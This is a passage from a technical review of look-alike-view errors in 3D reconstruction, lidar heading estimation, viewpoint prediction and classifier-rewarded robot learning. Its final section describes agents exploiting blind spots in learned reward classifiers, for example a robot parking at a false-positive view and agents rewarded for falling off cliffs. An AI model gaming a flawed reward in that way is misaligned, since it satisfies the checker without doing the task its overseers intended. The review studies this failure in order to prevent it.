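Unlike a pose search, reconstruction keeps every link that scores above the threshold, and a single false link can ruin the model. A stricter threshold removes more false links but also some true ones, and losing those may split the model into pieces.

On seven landmark collections, a threshold of 0.5 gave four correct models, and every threshold tested from 0.6 to 0.9 gave six. The Church of the Savior on Spilled Blood in St Petersburg needed a threshold of 0.97, but that split the model of Berlin Cathedral unnecessarily. Using one threshold for all 16 collections, Cai and colleagues reconstructed 12 correctly. The best earlier method, which checks the finished model for geometric contradictions, reconstructed 10 correctly.

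### Doppelgangers++

The first classifier was much less reliable away from famous landmarks. In *Doppelgangers++*, Xiangli, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested it on street photographs from Mapillary, a public collection with recorded locations, where its average precision was only 56.6. They also found that it needed different thresholds for different sites, such as 0.97 for the church in St Petersburg and 0.6 for the Rialto Bridge in Venice. To choose these thresholds, someone has to know what the finished 3D model should look like.

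Their new dataset, VisymScenes, has 258,000 photographs from 149 sites in 15 countries, including homes, offices and ordinary streets. The recording devices stored each photograph's position and direction, so the researchers could derive labels from geometry instead of category names. They again started with pairs that COLMAP had matched. If the two cameras were far apart, the pair became a negative. For cameras closer together, the label depended on where their viewing lines crossed:

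- If the lines met in front of both cameras and the viewing directions differed by more than 160 degrees, the pair was a negative. Two people who photograph a house from opposite sides point their cameras towards each other in this way.
- If the lines met behind both cameras, the pair was a negative when the angle between them was larger than the diagonal field of view.
- If the lines met in front of one camera and behind the other, the pair was a negative when the two fields of view didn't overlap.

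The 160-degree rule relies on something solid standing between the cameras. Otherwise, two people facing each other across an open square could photograph some of the same paving. The rule suits VisymScenes because its contributors kept the camera on a subject and stood a reasonable distance from it. Similar rules identified positive pairs, and 26 of the sites supplied 47,000 training pairs.

Xiangli and colleagues also changed the classifier, replacing its maps of points and matches with the internal features of MASt3R, a network trained to work out 3D shape and matching points from two photographs. MASt3R's own 3D output often merges look-alike surfaces, but its features contain enough information to tell them apart. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues' network had learned to recognise birds even though the background dominated its answers. Xiangli's team left MASt3R unchanged and trained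 two small classification networks on its features. Retraining all of MASt3R did no better, and it lowered recall, the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts.

Each of the two networks scores the pair in both orders, which gives four scores. If most are above 0.5, the final score is the highest of the four. If most are below 0.5, it is the lowest, and if they are evenly split, it is the average. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 produce a final score of 0.9, although their average is 0.65. This rule separates the classes more clearly, but a pair can get a final score of 0.9 even when the four scores disagree.

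### New data or new features?

Xiangli and colleagues trained both the old and the new classifier with and without the VisymScenes pairs. In each cell below, the first number is average precision. The second number, which matters more for reconstruction, is the percentage of true pairs a classifier can keep while 99% of the pairs it accepts are correct.

| Classifier and training data | Landmarks | VisymScenes | Mapillary streets |
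|---|---|---|---|
| Old, landmarks only | 95.4 / 61.1 | 81.6 / 34.0 | 56.6 / 0.3 |
| Old, landmarks and VisymScenes | 95.6 / 61.4 | 93.8 / 62.3 | 69.2 / 0.0 |
| New, landmarks only | 98.0 / 69.0 | 93.6 / 54.2 | 95.0 / 31.0 |
| New, landmarks and VisymScenes | 98.1 / 64.2 | 99.1 / 90.1 | 96.8 / 73.6 |

The Mapillary results are the most informative, because neither training set includes that collection. Switching to the new classifier without new data raised average precision by 38 points, while training the old classifier on the new data raised it by 13. On the stricter measure, the new data didn't improve the old classifier's score but raised the new one's from 31.0% to 73.6%, so the broader data helped there only when the classifier had features that could use it.

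On the VisymScenes test sites, the new data and the new classifier each added about 12 points on their own. This comparison favored the data because the training and test photographs came from the same recording project. On landmarks, the new everyday scenes barely changed average precision and slightly lowered the new classifier's result on the stricter measure.

These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of the geometric features, because the new classifier also has a different design and combines four scores. But Chen and colleagues got similar results with features from another 3D network, Depth Anything 3. With a similar classifier on top of the unchanged network, average precision was 96.2 on landmarks and 99.2 on VisymScenes. Features from DINO, a network trained on single images without 3D information, had given Cai and colleagues only 62 to 63 on landmarks, though the comparison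 is somewhat unfair because DINO processed each photograph separately.

The new classifier also improved the finished models. Xiangli and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for all 21 test collections. They measured the share of photographs with known locations that ended up in the right place. The new classifier matched or beat the old one on every collection. For the Belvedere palace in Vienna, the share was 52% without a filter, 45% with the old classifier and 87% with the new one. The old classifier also did worse than no filter on two of the five VisymScenes sites.

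Many of the corrected models come in two or more pieces. The Belvedere model has one piece built from 457 photographs and another from 500. Splitting the model is correct if no photographs connect the two sides, but the program then can't determine how the pieces fit together.

Rejecting links can also make a reconstruction less accurate. Chen and colleagues tested filtering on 34 sequences with large changes in viewpoint and altitude, and scored the accuracy of the camera poses from 0 to 100, counting errors of up to 10 degrees. Doppelgangers++ lowered the score from 30.9 to 25.8 with COLMAP, which had found few reliable matches before filtering. The same filter raised the score from 29.5 to 45.1 with GLUEMAP, a newer program that relies less on such matches.

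### Do newer reconstruction networks still merge opposite sides?

Since 2024, researchers have built networks that output camera positions and 3D shape directly from a set of photographs, without a separate matching step. These networks can still merge look-alike surfaces.

*Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026) reports that π³, the most accurate feedforward network in its comparison, collapsed a building with four similar sides and confused similar rooms in indoor scenes. The paper's own system, GLUEMAP, still uses π³, but only on small groups of photographs that Doppelgangers++ has checked first. On indoor scenes with little overlap between photographs, removing this check lowered the pose score, which counts errors of up to 20 degrees, from 92.1 to 32.3. Some of that drop may come from pairs of photographs that don't overlap,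 because the check removes those too.

GLUEMAP also varies its threshold. It starts at 0.8 and lowers the threshold in steps of 0.1 until the links connect all the photographs or the threshold reaches 0.2. This avoids splitting the model, but it can let in pairs that the classifier rates as more likely false than true.

More photographs can be enough to tell opposite sides of a building apart without a classifier. Xiao and colleagues gave VGGT, another reconstruction network, eight photographs of a scene with repeated structures, including views that connected two similar-looking areas. VGGT reconstructed the scene correctly, but when it received only one photograph from each area, it merged the two areas. This is a single example, but it suggests that views from the corners of a building may be as useful as a better classifier.

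Small cues can also be enough to tell views apart. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) describes tests of VGGT on computer-generated circles of identical bottles and vases. When light from one side cast shadows that broke the symmetry, VGGT could use them, but classical methods could not. With symmetric lighting, every method failed because the views were indistinguishable.

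Training on more varied sets of photographs also helps. *Long-Tail Internet Photo Reconstruction* (Li, Xiangli and colleagues, 2026) argues that these networks learn mostly from densely photographed scenes, where neighbouring views overlap heavily. When the researchers retrained π³ on small sets of photographs spread across different parts of a landmark, it became more reliable on symmetric buildings. The new examples covered a situation that the original training had largely left out, though they weren't labelled negatives.

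The training data for such networks often comes from programs like COLMAP, so a reconstruction that wrongly joins opposite sides of a building can be treated as correct. One large public collection contains such a reconstruction. To avoid these errors, the researchers rebuilt the scenes with a doppelganger classifier and checked the results by hand against maps and satellite images. They discarded 609 of 2,474 scenes because of moving objects, reconstruction errors or inconsistent geometry.

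A network can also make the reverse mistake and turn one building into several. In *When Wider Views Fail*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave three networks ten computer-generated views of a building, spread over arcs from 30 degrees to a full circle. When the views covered the full circle, VGGT and Pi3X (an extension of π³) produced displaced copies of the building. They scored between 9 and 24 out of 100 for surface accuracy and completeness. VGGT-Ω, a newer version of VGGT, scored 86 on one of the two buildings tested and 95 on the other.

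*VGGT-Ω* (2026) reports training on 15 times as much supervised data as earlier work, which may explain part of the improvement, though its design changed too. The test also favoured VGGT-Ω because the reference models were its own reconstructions from 70 views. If it had merged similar sides in both the reference and the tested reconstruction, the score would not have shown the error. The published tests show that π³ and VGGT could still merge look-alike surfaces in 2026, but not whether VGGT-Ω does.

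*Ground-to-Satellite Localization in Unconstrained Image Collections for 3D Scene Reconstruction* (2026) notes that false links often survive doppelganger detection in highly repetitive scenes, and uses satellite images to sort out the pieces of the reconstruction afterwards.

### Look-alike places in robot mapping

A robot that maps buildings as it moves has a similar problem. Its estimate of its position gradually drifts, and it corrects the drift when it recognises a place it has already visited, a process called loop closure. If the robot mistakes a corridor in one building for a similar corridor in another, the mapping software may force the two to coincide and warp the whole map, as the review *Going Places* (2025) explains. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) lists symmetrical buildings among the causes of such errors.

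Mapping software therefore tends to use strict thresholds. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), loop-closure modules often reject unreliable matches, even at the risk of missing true ones. A missed match leaves some drift uncorrected, but the robot may get another chance to correct it later.

Unlike a collection of tourist photographs, a robot also has a rough record of how it has moved. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) describes a system that uses this record to search only places consistent with the robot's recent path. On a route with look-alike places, the estimated position repeatedly jumped to the wrong area when the system searched the whole map, but stayed close to the true position when the search was restricted. The experiment covered one route, chosen to show this problem, so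 it doesn't measure how often the method works. The restriction is also least reliable after a long journey, when drift has made the robot's position uncertain and recognising a familiar place would help most.

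## Opposite-direction errors when every view was in the training data

Detectors for self-driving cars are trained on traffic running in every direction, so their training data include cars seen from the front, the back and both sides. Some of these detectors still predict a car's heading backwards, so a reversal does not prove that the training set lacked negative examples. The loss may not penalise reversals, or the front and back of a car may hardly differ in the input.

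### A loss that ignores reversals

Many driving systems detect cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The detector draws a box around each car and estimates its heading. A box turned by 180 degrees covers exactly the same patch of road, so several widely used detectors train the heading on the sine of its error:

heading loss = ℓ(sin(predicted heading − true heading))

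Here ℓ is the smooth L1 loss, usually defined as x²/2 when x is between −1 and 1, and |x| − 1/2 otherwise.

The sine of the error is zero at both 0 and 180 degrees, so a complete reversal has zero loss. Errors of 10 and 170 degrees both have a sine of 0.174 and a loss of about 0.015. Training lowers the loss in small steps, which move an error of 170 degrees toward 180. The loss therefore doesn't correct reversed headings, and it pushes nearly reversed ones toward a full reversal.

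Unlike the cabinet classifier, such a detector has already seen cars from every side, so a larger training set wouldn't help.

*Semantic Voxels* (Fei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard fix, a separate classifier that chooses between the two opposite directions. This classifier trains on its own cross-entropy loss, which does penalize reversals. The detector's total loss multiplies the box and heading errors by 2.0 and the direction error by only 0.2.

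*Radar Voxel Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Nobis, Shafiei and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant in which the network predicts the sine of the angle between the car and a fixed reference direction. Cars at 10 and 170 degrees from the reference both have a sine of 0.174, so the direction classifier separates them by predicting whether the angle is less than 90 degrees. The average heading error was 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) with this method, compared with 0.57 radians (about 33 degrees) when the network predicted the angle directly. The average includes smaller errors as well as reversals, but a full reversal is an error of 180 degrees, so at most 11% of the cars can have been fully reversed after the change.

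Average precision, the usual score for detectors, can also hide reversals because it counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, and a reversed box overlaps it perfectly. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) gives the example of a moving object detected with its heading reversed. The detection gets 1.0 on the usual score. On a score that allows for a processing delay of 100 milliseconds, it gets 0.25, while a detection with the correct heading still gets 1.0. For an almost stationary object, the reversal doesn't affect the new score until the delay is much longer.

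### Predicting the probability of a reversal

A direction classifier supplies the missing penalty, but it still needs input that distinguishes front from back. A distant car may appear in a lidar scan as only a few points. Cui, Chou and colleagues at Uber's self-driving group therefore built a detector that also outputs the probability that its estimated heading is reversed (*Uncertainty-Aware Vehicle Orientation Estimation for Joint Detection-Prediction Models*, 2020).

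They compared several losses. A "half-range" loss uses the sine and cosine of twice the heading, which are the same for opposite directions. A "full-range" loss uses the sine and cosine of the heading itself. With the usual smooth L1 loss, the values for a single heading are:

| Heading error | Half-range loss | Full-range loss | Sum of the two | New loss, without its classifier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
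| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The full-range loss penalizes a reversed box more than a box that lies across the lane. Cui and colleagues suspected that these large penalties use up capacity the network needs for placing boxes accurately.

The new loss computes the full-range loss for both the predicted heading and its opposite, and keeps the smaller value. It then adds the half-range loss and a cross-entropy term for the reversal probability, with the label "reversed" if the opposite heading fits better. After training, the system turns any heading by 180 degrees if its reversal probability exceeds 0.5. For example, a heading that is 170 degrees off with a reversal probability of 0.9 is turned, which leaves an error of 10 degrees and a reversal probability of 0.1.

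Cui and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each detector received half a second of lidar scans and a map. They counted a vehicle as moving if it went faster than 0.5 metres per second. For the half-range method, which can't tell front from back, they took the heading from the vehicle's predicted path.

| Method | Average precision | Average heading error, all vehicles | Average heading error, moving vehicles |
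|---|---|---|---|
| Half-range | 60.8 | 59.9° | 4.7° |
| Full-range | 57.1 | 8.2° | 2.4° |
| New loss with reversal probability | 60.7 | 9.6° | 2.2° |

The new method's average error is 9.6 degrees, but only 1.7 degrees if we ignore reversals. The difference must come from reversals, which implies that the method reversed between 4 and 5% of the vehicles. The same calculation implies that the half-range method reversed about a third. Among moving vehicles, the new method reversed at most about 1%.

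Parked vehicles therefore account for most of the reversals. A moving car's path shows its direction, but half a second of scans of a parked car shows the same shape repeatedly. The detector gave higher reversal probabilities to stationary vehicles, and vehicles with higher probabilities had larger heading errors on average. A planning system could use these probabilities to prepare for a parked car pulling out in either direction.

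The reversal probability improved box placement and helped identify unreliable headings, but it didn't make reversals rarer. A version without it, trained on the sum of the half-range and full-range losses, had a lower average heading error of 7.8 degrees.

### Reversals in a 2026 detector

In *GeoPillars*, Dumbre, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained seven lidar detectors on 123,364 scans from CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them on scans containing 313,179 cars. They counted a reversal whenever a detector found a car but got its heading wrong by more than 90 degrees. Their own design reversed 0.80% of the cars it found, about half the rate of an older design with the same output resolution. CenterPoint, a standard detector, reversed 3.66% when it ran on a finer grid with more points.

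Gaps in coverage are unlikely to explain these errors. Dumbre and colleagues split the data by individual scan, so for 95% of the test scans, the training set included a scan taken half a second earlier or later. Measuring angles precisely doesn't prevent reversals either. When reversals are ignored, CenterPoint's average heading error was 2.4 degrees, slightly better than the new design's 2.7, but it predicted that cars faced the opposite way more than four times as often.

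In simulated traffic, about 45% of the test cars pointed in one of two exactly opposite directions because they followed lanes parallel to the test vehicle, so the detectors often had to choose between the two. A fault in the data collection also gave every lidar point the same brightness, so the detectors could use only shape. Brightness might help distinguish a car's front from its back on real roads, but experiments with these detectors couldn't test that. The detectors kept at most 12% of their accuracy on real scans, so their reversal rates are weak evidence about real traffic.

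### Half turns and reflections in photographs

Photographs show headlights, windscreens and other details that lidar can miss. *Viewpoints and Keypoints* (Tulsiani and Malik, 2014) trained a network to predict the viewpoint of cars, chairs, aeroplanes and other everyday objects from single photographs. The network chose one of several ranges for each angle, so every photograph of a front also trained it to reject the opposite range.

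Tulsiani and Malik sorted its predictions of the horizontal direction as follows:

| Predicted direction | Share of objects |
|---|---|
| Within 20° of the correct one | 83.7% |
| 20° to 40° off | 5.7% |
| Wrong, but within 20° after a half turn | 5.8% |
| Wrong, but within 20° after a front-to-back reflection | 6.5% |
| Other errors | 2.9% |

A reflection swaps "towards the camera" and "away from it" but keeps left and right. If a car points towards the camera and slightly to the right, its reflection points away and slightly to the right. From a distance and at the car's own level, both views have the same outline, because the left and right sides of a car match. A half turn would point the car away and slightly to the left, which mirrors the outline. For a car that points straight at the camera, the reflection and the half turn are the same view, so the categories overlap and the shares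 add up to more than 100%.

Of all predictions, 16.3% missed by more than 20 degrees. If these errors had been spread evenly over the remaining directions, about 2% of all predictions would have landed within 20 degrees of the opposite view, but nearly three times as many did.

On a test that allowed errors of up to 30 degrees, the network got 87% of the largest third of objects right, but 75% of the smallest third and 65% of those partly hidden or cut off. These figures reflect errors of every kind, but we would expect this pattern if the network often needs small details to distinguish two similar outlines.

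In *Render for CNN*, Su, Qi and colleagues (2015) trained a network on far more examples, combining 2.4 million rendered pictures of 3D models in 12 categories with real photographs. The network chose among 360 horizontal directions. Its loss gave some credit for directions near the correct one and the least for the opposite direction, so unlike the sine loss, it penalized reversals.

They then plotted the network's internal features for photographs of cars. Neighbouring viewpoints lay next to each other, and opposite viewpoints also tended to lie close. One trip around the car traced a double loop in the plot, much like the cabinet's outline cue. Flattening thousands of features into two dimensions distorts distances, so the plot can't show exactly how close the opposite views are. The features of a network trained only to detect objects showed no clear pattern of viewpoints.

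When a car faced directly towards or away from the camera, the network often gave high confidence to both directions. The correct direction was often its second-ranked prediction, so counting either of the top two predictions raised accuracy by around 15% when the test allowed large angular errors.

*PoseContrast* (Xiao, Du and Marlet, 2021) changes the features directly. Its loss pushes the features of two images apart with a weight equal to their difference in pose divided by 180 degrees. An opposite view gets a weight of 1, and a view 20 degrees away gets 0.11. This weighting is nearly the reverse of training on near misses, and it should separate the two halves of the double loop. But the method doesn't account for symmetry, so for a plain box the loss would push apart the features of two identical images.

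### Clues from the surroundings

In *Context-based Object Viewpoint Estimation*, Oramas, De Raedt and Tuytelaars (2017) tested a program on street photographs that showed at least two cars. The program adjusted each car's estimated viewpoint using the positions and estimated viewpoints of the others. With the best of their three detectors, this reduced confusions between neighbouring directions but left the number of opposite-direction errors about the same. A likely reason is that traffic runs both ways along a street, so the other cars indicate the line of the road more clearly than the direction of travel along it.

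Lane markings can show which way a car is facing on roads where traffic keeps to one side. *AutoExpert* (2025), a system for labelling driving data, prompts a vision-language model to classify the visible part of a car as front, rear or side. If the answer is front or rear, the instructions require the model to check it against lane lines, the shape of the road and the surrounding traffic. The check is least useful in a car park, where neighbouring cars may have reversed into their spaces.

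### How current models represent several answers

A system that must return one direction has no good answer for a bench that looks the same from the front and back. Suppose the two correct headings are 0 and 180 degrees, and training penalises the squared distance between the predicted and correct directions, each drawn as an arrow of length 1. For a prediction θ, the total penalty over the two cases is

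(2 − 2 cos θ) + (2 + 2 cos θ) = 4

The total is 4 for every θ, so training does not favor a correct heading over a sideways one. Scarvelis, Benhaim and Zhang (2025) prove the equivalent result for three-dimensional rotations in *Symmetry-Robust 3D Orientation Estimation*.

Their own system orients complete 3D shapes in two stages. The first stage finds the orientation up to one of the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself, which include quarter turns and half turns. The second, a classifier they call the "flipper", chooses among those 24 rotations. Training used complete shapes rotated at random in all directions, so it covered every orientation and no side of a shape was hidden. The system still got the upward direction wrong for 11% of new shapes. Most of these errors were close to 90 or 180 degrees, which suggests that the flipper caused them.

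The flipper can also return a list of answers. It adds orientations, from most to least probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using a separate group of shapes. Half of the lists had no more than two entries, and 90% had no more than eight. When the best entry on the list counted as the answer, the average mismatch with the correct shape fell to about a quarter. This helps when a person can pick from the list, but a robot working alone would need another way to choose.

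Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orient Anything V2*, build symmetry into the answer itself. From a photograph, their model gives each horizontal direction i a probability proportional to

exp(cos(n(i − φ)) / σ²)

where φ is the direction of one front, σ sets the width of the peaks, and n is the number of fronts. With n = 1 there is one peak. With n = 2 and φ = 30 degrees, there are equal peaks at 30 and 210. With n = 0 all directions are equally likely, as for a ball. The training data included 600,000 computer-generated objects labelled with zero, one, two or four fronts.

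On a set of photographs with eight possible directions, the model was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% for its predecessor. It was less accurate at recognising symmetry. Given one rendering of an object, it chose the correct number of fronts 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing. If it wrongly gives an armchair two fronts, it treats a reversed armchair as correct.

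The published results don't give a separate rate of reversals, and the tests could miss some. Most test collections list only one correct direction, even for symmetric objects. When the model predicted several directions, the researchers scored the one closest to facing the camera. If the model predicted two fronts for an armchair, that rule could count an undecided answer as correct.

Two equal peaks can mean that both directions are right, as with a symmetric table, and a robot may use either. They can also mean that only one is right and the system doesn't know which, as with a parked car in the distance. Orient Anything V2 represents the first case with the number of fronts, and Cui and colleagues represent the second with a reversal probability, but the flipper's list doesn't distinguish between the two.

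### Finding the cause of a reversal

Developers can check the loss first, because this requires no new data. They take a correct prediction, rotate it by 180 degrees and compute the loss again. If the loss hasn't changed, training with it can't correct reversals, and the system needs a direction classifier or a loss that distinguishes angles across the full 360 degrees. They should run the same check on the test score, since average precision would count a reversed car as correct.

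If the loss does rise, developers can look for missing views by counting the training images in each range of directions. They can then retrain the system twice, once with additional back views and once with the same number of additional fronts and near misses. Missing negatives are the likely cause if only the first version stops accepting new photographs of the back. The second version is needed because more data alone might improve the system. This test would probably change little in the driving examples, because the training sets already contained cars facing both ways.

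Retraining the system on sharper input, such as larger images, denser scans or a longer recording, tests whether the distinguishing detail was too faint. The labels and viewpoints should stay the same. The comparison of moving and parked vehicles resembles this test because movement adds a strong cue, but moving vehicles are also more likely to be in a marked lane, where the map helps. Comparing the same parked cars at different distances would be cleaner. More pixels didn't clearly help Multi-SPARC with displays, but a negative result needs careful interpretation because a network may fail to use detail that is present.

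Asking people to tell the views apart helps to show whether the images contain enough information to do so. People first see the images exactly as the system receives them, with the same size and cropping. With 100 images, half of them fronts and half backs, someone who guesses will get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. If people do well and the system doesn't, the images contain the information and the problem is in the training or the network. If people do badly, they then try the original photographs. Success on those means that shrinking or cropping removed the detail, while failure suggests that the photographs don't show it either. People may do badly on lidar scans because they have no practice reading them, so testing those scans requires experienced annotators.

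## Robots trained on the verdict of a success classifier

When a robot learns by trial and error and a classifier's output determines what counts as success, training steers the robot towards producing whatever images the classifier scores highly, including false positives that random testing would seldom find.

### A classifier's score as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts its policy, the program that chooses actions from sensor readings, to increase the total reward. The robot can learn a task without being shown how to do it, but there must be a way to measure whether it has succeeded. Engineers often add sensors for this, such as an accelerometer on a door.

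Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used a classifier instead. It estimates from a camera image the probability p that the task is done, and the robot receives

reward = ln p

The reward is −0.01 when p is 0.99 and −4.6 when p is 0.01. The logarithm also rewards early progress, because raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1.

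This reward is the negative of the cross-entropy loss for the label "yes". Training a robot on a fixed classifier lowers that loss by changing the images, whereas training the classifier lowers it by changing the weights while the images stay the same.

Suppose a robot can drive around the cabinet from the worked example and receives that classifier's score as its reward. The front earns −0.003 and the back −0.007, both close to the maximum of 0. The reward is lowest, about −75, almost exactly at the side. A robot that starts behind that point and moves in small steps that raise its reward will drive to the back and stay there. The blind spot covers only 8% of directions, but the robot ends up in it from nearly half of all starting directions.

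According to Singh and colleagues, builders can avoid this with a fixed classifier only if its negatives cover every state the robot could reach.

### VICE and active queries

An alternative is to collect negatives while the robot learns. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this called VICE. The user supplies examples of the finished task as positives. The robot acts for a while and records what it sees, and the classifier learns to separate the user's examples from these recordings. The policy then trains on the updated classifier's score, and the cycle repeats.

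If the robot finds a false positive, its recordings of that state become negative examples in the next round. A robot that drives to the back of the cabinet collects the back views that the original training set lacked.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from a robot moving at random. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. On average, it finished 2.7 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.6 metres with VICE. When the objective was to reach the goal at least once, rather than to stay there, the robot finished 3.9 metres away with the fixed classifier, further than it had started.

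A robot moving at random probably stays near its starting point, so the negatives may have covered only a small area. But false positives can't explain the whole difference. A robot rewarded only for being in the goal area finished 1.6 metres away, also farther than with VICE. That reward has no false positives, but it gives no guidance until the robot arrives. Part of VICE's advantage may come from a score that rises gradually along the way.

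Singh and colleagues added active queries, in which the robot occasionally shows a person an image and asks whether the task is done. It picks the image that the classifier has scored highest since the last query. They also tried asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain, the usual choice in active learning, but this worked less well. The robot learns to reach images that score highly, so a confident false positive does more damage than uncertainty about an image that the robot has no reason to revisit.

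### Results on a real robot

Singh and colleagues tested four methods on a robot arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The user supplied 80 images of success for each task. The robot then practised for 90 minutes to 4 hours, and the methods that used queries asked 25, 50 and 75 questions respectively. The table shows success rates over 10 trials.

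| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE alone | Queries alone | VICE and queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelving a book | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The cloth task fits the missing-negatives explanation best, because VICE by itself raised success from 0% to 100%. But on the pushing task, VICE by itself scored 0%, even though it treated every state the robot visited as a negative.

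In the combined method, a query changes the training data only when the person answers "yes", which adds the image as a new positive. Images that get a "no" are already among VICE's negatives. The improvement over VICE alone must therefore come from the additional examples of success.

VICE usually needs thousands of positive examples, and Fu and colleagues used 10,000 for a simulated pushing task. With only 80, a network can memorise them and reject real successes that look slightly different.

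Singh and colleagues also trained the classifier on blends of images, so that a mixture of 70% success and 30% failure had the label 0.7, which made the score change more gradually. The blending greatly helped on two of three simulated tasks and slightly hurt on the third. The table therefore shows that the combined method works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of missing negatives.

A classifier trained on hand-picked examples can also be enough. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package for robot learning that offers an ordinary classifier, VICE or a hand-written reward. With an ordinary classifier, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of routing a cable into a clip and all 100 trials of moving an object between two bins. It started with 20 human demonstrations and a small working area, so it was less likely to enter unfamiliar states.

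### When successes count as failures

VICE labels every recorded state as a negative, which is nearly always correct while the robot is still failing. As the robot improves, more of its recordings show successes, and VICE mislabels these as negatives.

Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of the user's and the robot's images and can't tell their successes apart. If a share s of the robot's images show success, the loss on successful images is lowest at

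confidence = 1 / (1 + s)

The classifier's confidence in an image of success falls from 1 when the robot always fails to 0.67 when half of the robot's images show success, and to 0.5 when all of them do. Successes would still score above failures. But the user's photographs may differ from the robot's images in some accidental way, such as the lighting. The classifier can then lower its loss by relying on that difference, and the robot's successes may score as low as its failures.

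VICE has a partial defence against this. Its classifier computes

D = e^f / (e^f + π)

where D is the probability that an example came from the user, π is the probability with which the policy chose its action, and f is the score that serves as the reward. D can fall to 0.5 without making f useless. In theory, f settles at the logarithm of the probability of success, but this assumes that training reaches its ideal end point.

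Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much such mislabelling hurts a related method. In a simple simulated world, an agent had to follow instructions such as "go to the yellow key". A classifier learned to separate the agent's recordings from expert demonstrations, and its score was the agent's reward. With about 2,000 demonstrations, the agent succeeded 52.3% of the time. Removing its successful recordings from the classifier's negative examples raised the rate to 99.5%. With 125,000 demonstrations, the same change raised it only from 98.7% to 99.7%.

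This filter requires knowing which attempts succeeded, which is what the classifier is meant to determine. Żołna and colleagues therefore also paired each of the agent's recordings with a different, randomly chosen instruction. A recording of a walk to the yellow key, paired with "go to the red ball", is almost certainly a true negative. They combined this with a second classifier that learned to reject unfinished demonstrations. With about 2,000 demonstrations, the agent succeeded 98.9% of the time, without access to the true outcomes.

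A method can also give the robot's recordings a label between "yes" and "no". Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, trained a classifier to predict future success. It labels the user's examples 1 and gives each state the robot visits the label

γw / (1 + γw)

where w is the classifier's current estimate of the probability of success from the next state onwards, and γ is slightly below 1, so that later success counts for less. If w is 0, the label is 0. If w is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the label is 0.33. A state on the way to success therefore doesn't count as a plain failure. The method completed simulated tasks that VICE couldn't, such as picking up a hammer and driving in a nail.

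Eysenbach and colleagues also show that examples of success alone can't determine how likely a state is to be a success. Suppose a user's photographs show 80 cups stored successfully on a high shelf and 20 on a low one. If the user tried the high shelf 100 times and the low one 20 times, the success rates were 80% and 100%. The photographs would be the same if the user had tried the high shelf 80 times and the low one 100 times, but the rates would be 100% and 20%. Negatives can supply the missing information, but only if they reflect how often each kind of state occurs.

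### False positives or false negatives

Collecting more negatives reduces false positives, but it can add false negatives if some of the new labels are wrong. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the two kinds of error on a simulated arm that had to reach a point in space. They started with the correct reward and randomly relabeled either some failures as successes or some successes as failures. The arm could still learn when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

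Equal error rates can produce different numbers of errors, though. If 10 of 1,000 steps are successes, a 10% false-negative rate removes one correct reward, while a 10% false-positive rate adds 99 wrong ones. Some of the difference may come from this imbalance.

When a classifier's errors are random, every failure has the same chance of a false reward. Training then doesn't favor any particular failure, and real success still earns the highest reward on average. A classifier with a blind spot rewards the same failure every time, so the robot can learn to produce it.

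In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested reward errors tied to particular locations in three game-like environments. One version of the reward signal left out some correct rewards. Another kept them all but added a small one-time reward at certain wrong locations. The false rewards did more harm than the missing ones. The researchers caution that their tasks offered very few correct rewards, which may exaggerate the difference.

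Agents trained on rewards from vision-language models, which compared a recording of the agent with an instruction, scored 41% to 49% lower than agents rewarded only for exploring new situations. In one game, an agent received rewards for falling off cliffs. The models also gave high scores to recordings played backwards, in which the agent undoes the task.

One of their remedies was to discount an instruction that the model accepted too often:

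reward = max(accepted − frequency, 0)

Here "accepted" is 1 if the score passes a strict threshold and 0 otherwise, and "frequency" is the share of recent steps that passed it. If the model accepts 30% of recent steps, each accepted step earns a reward of 0.7. With this change, scores rose by an average of 67% across the three games for one reward model and 22% for another, although both did worse in one of the games. The method gives fewer false rewards but misses more real successes.

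Training language models on automatically checked answers involves the same two errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes earlier work in which an imbalance between them led a model to produce only a narrow range of outputs.

These experiments support strict acceptance thresholds, but such thresholds won't catch false positives with scores near 1. The cabinet classifier's score of 0.993 at the back would pass a threshold of 0.85 or even 0.99.

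### What a set of near misses leaves out

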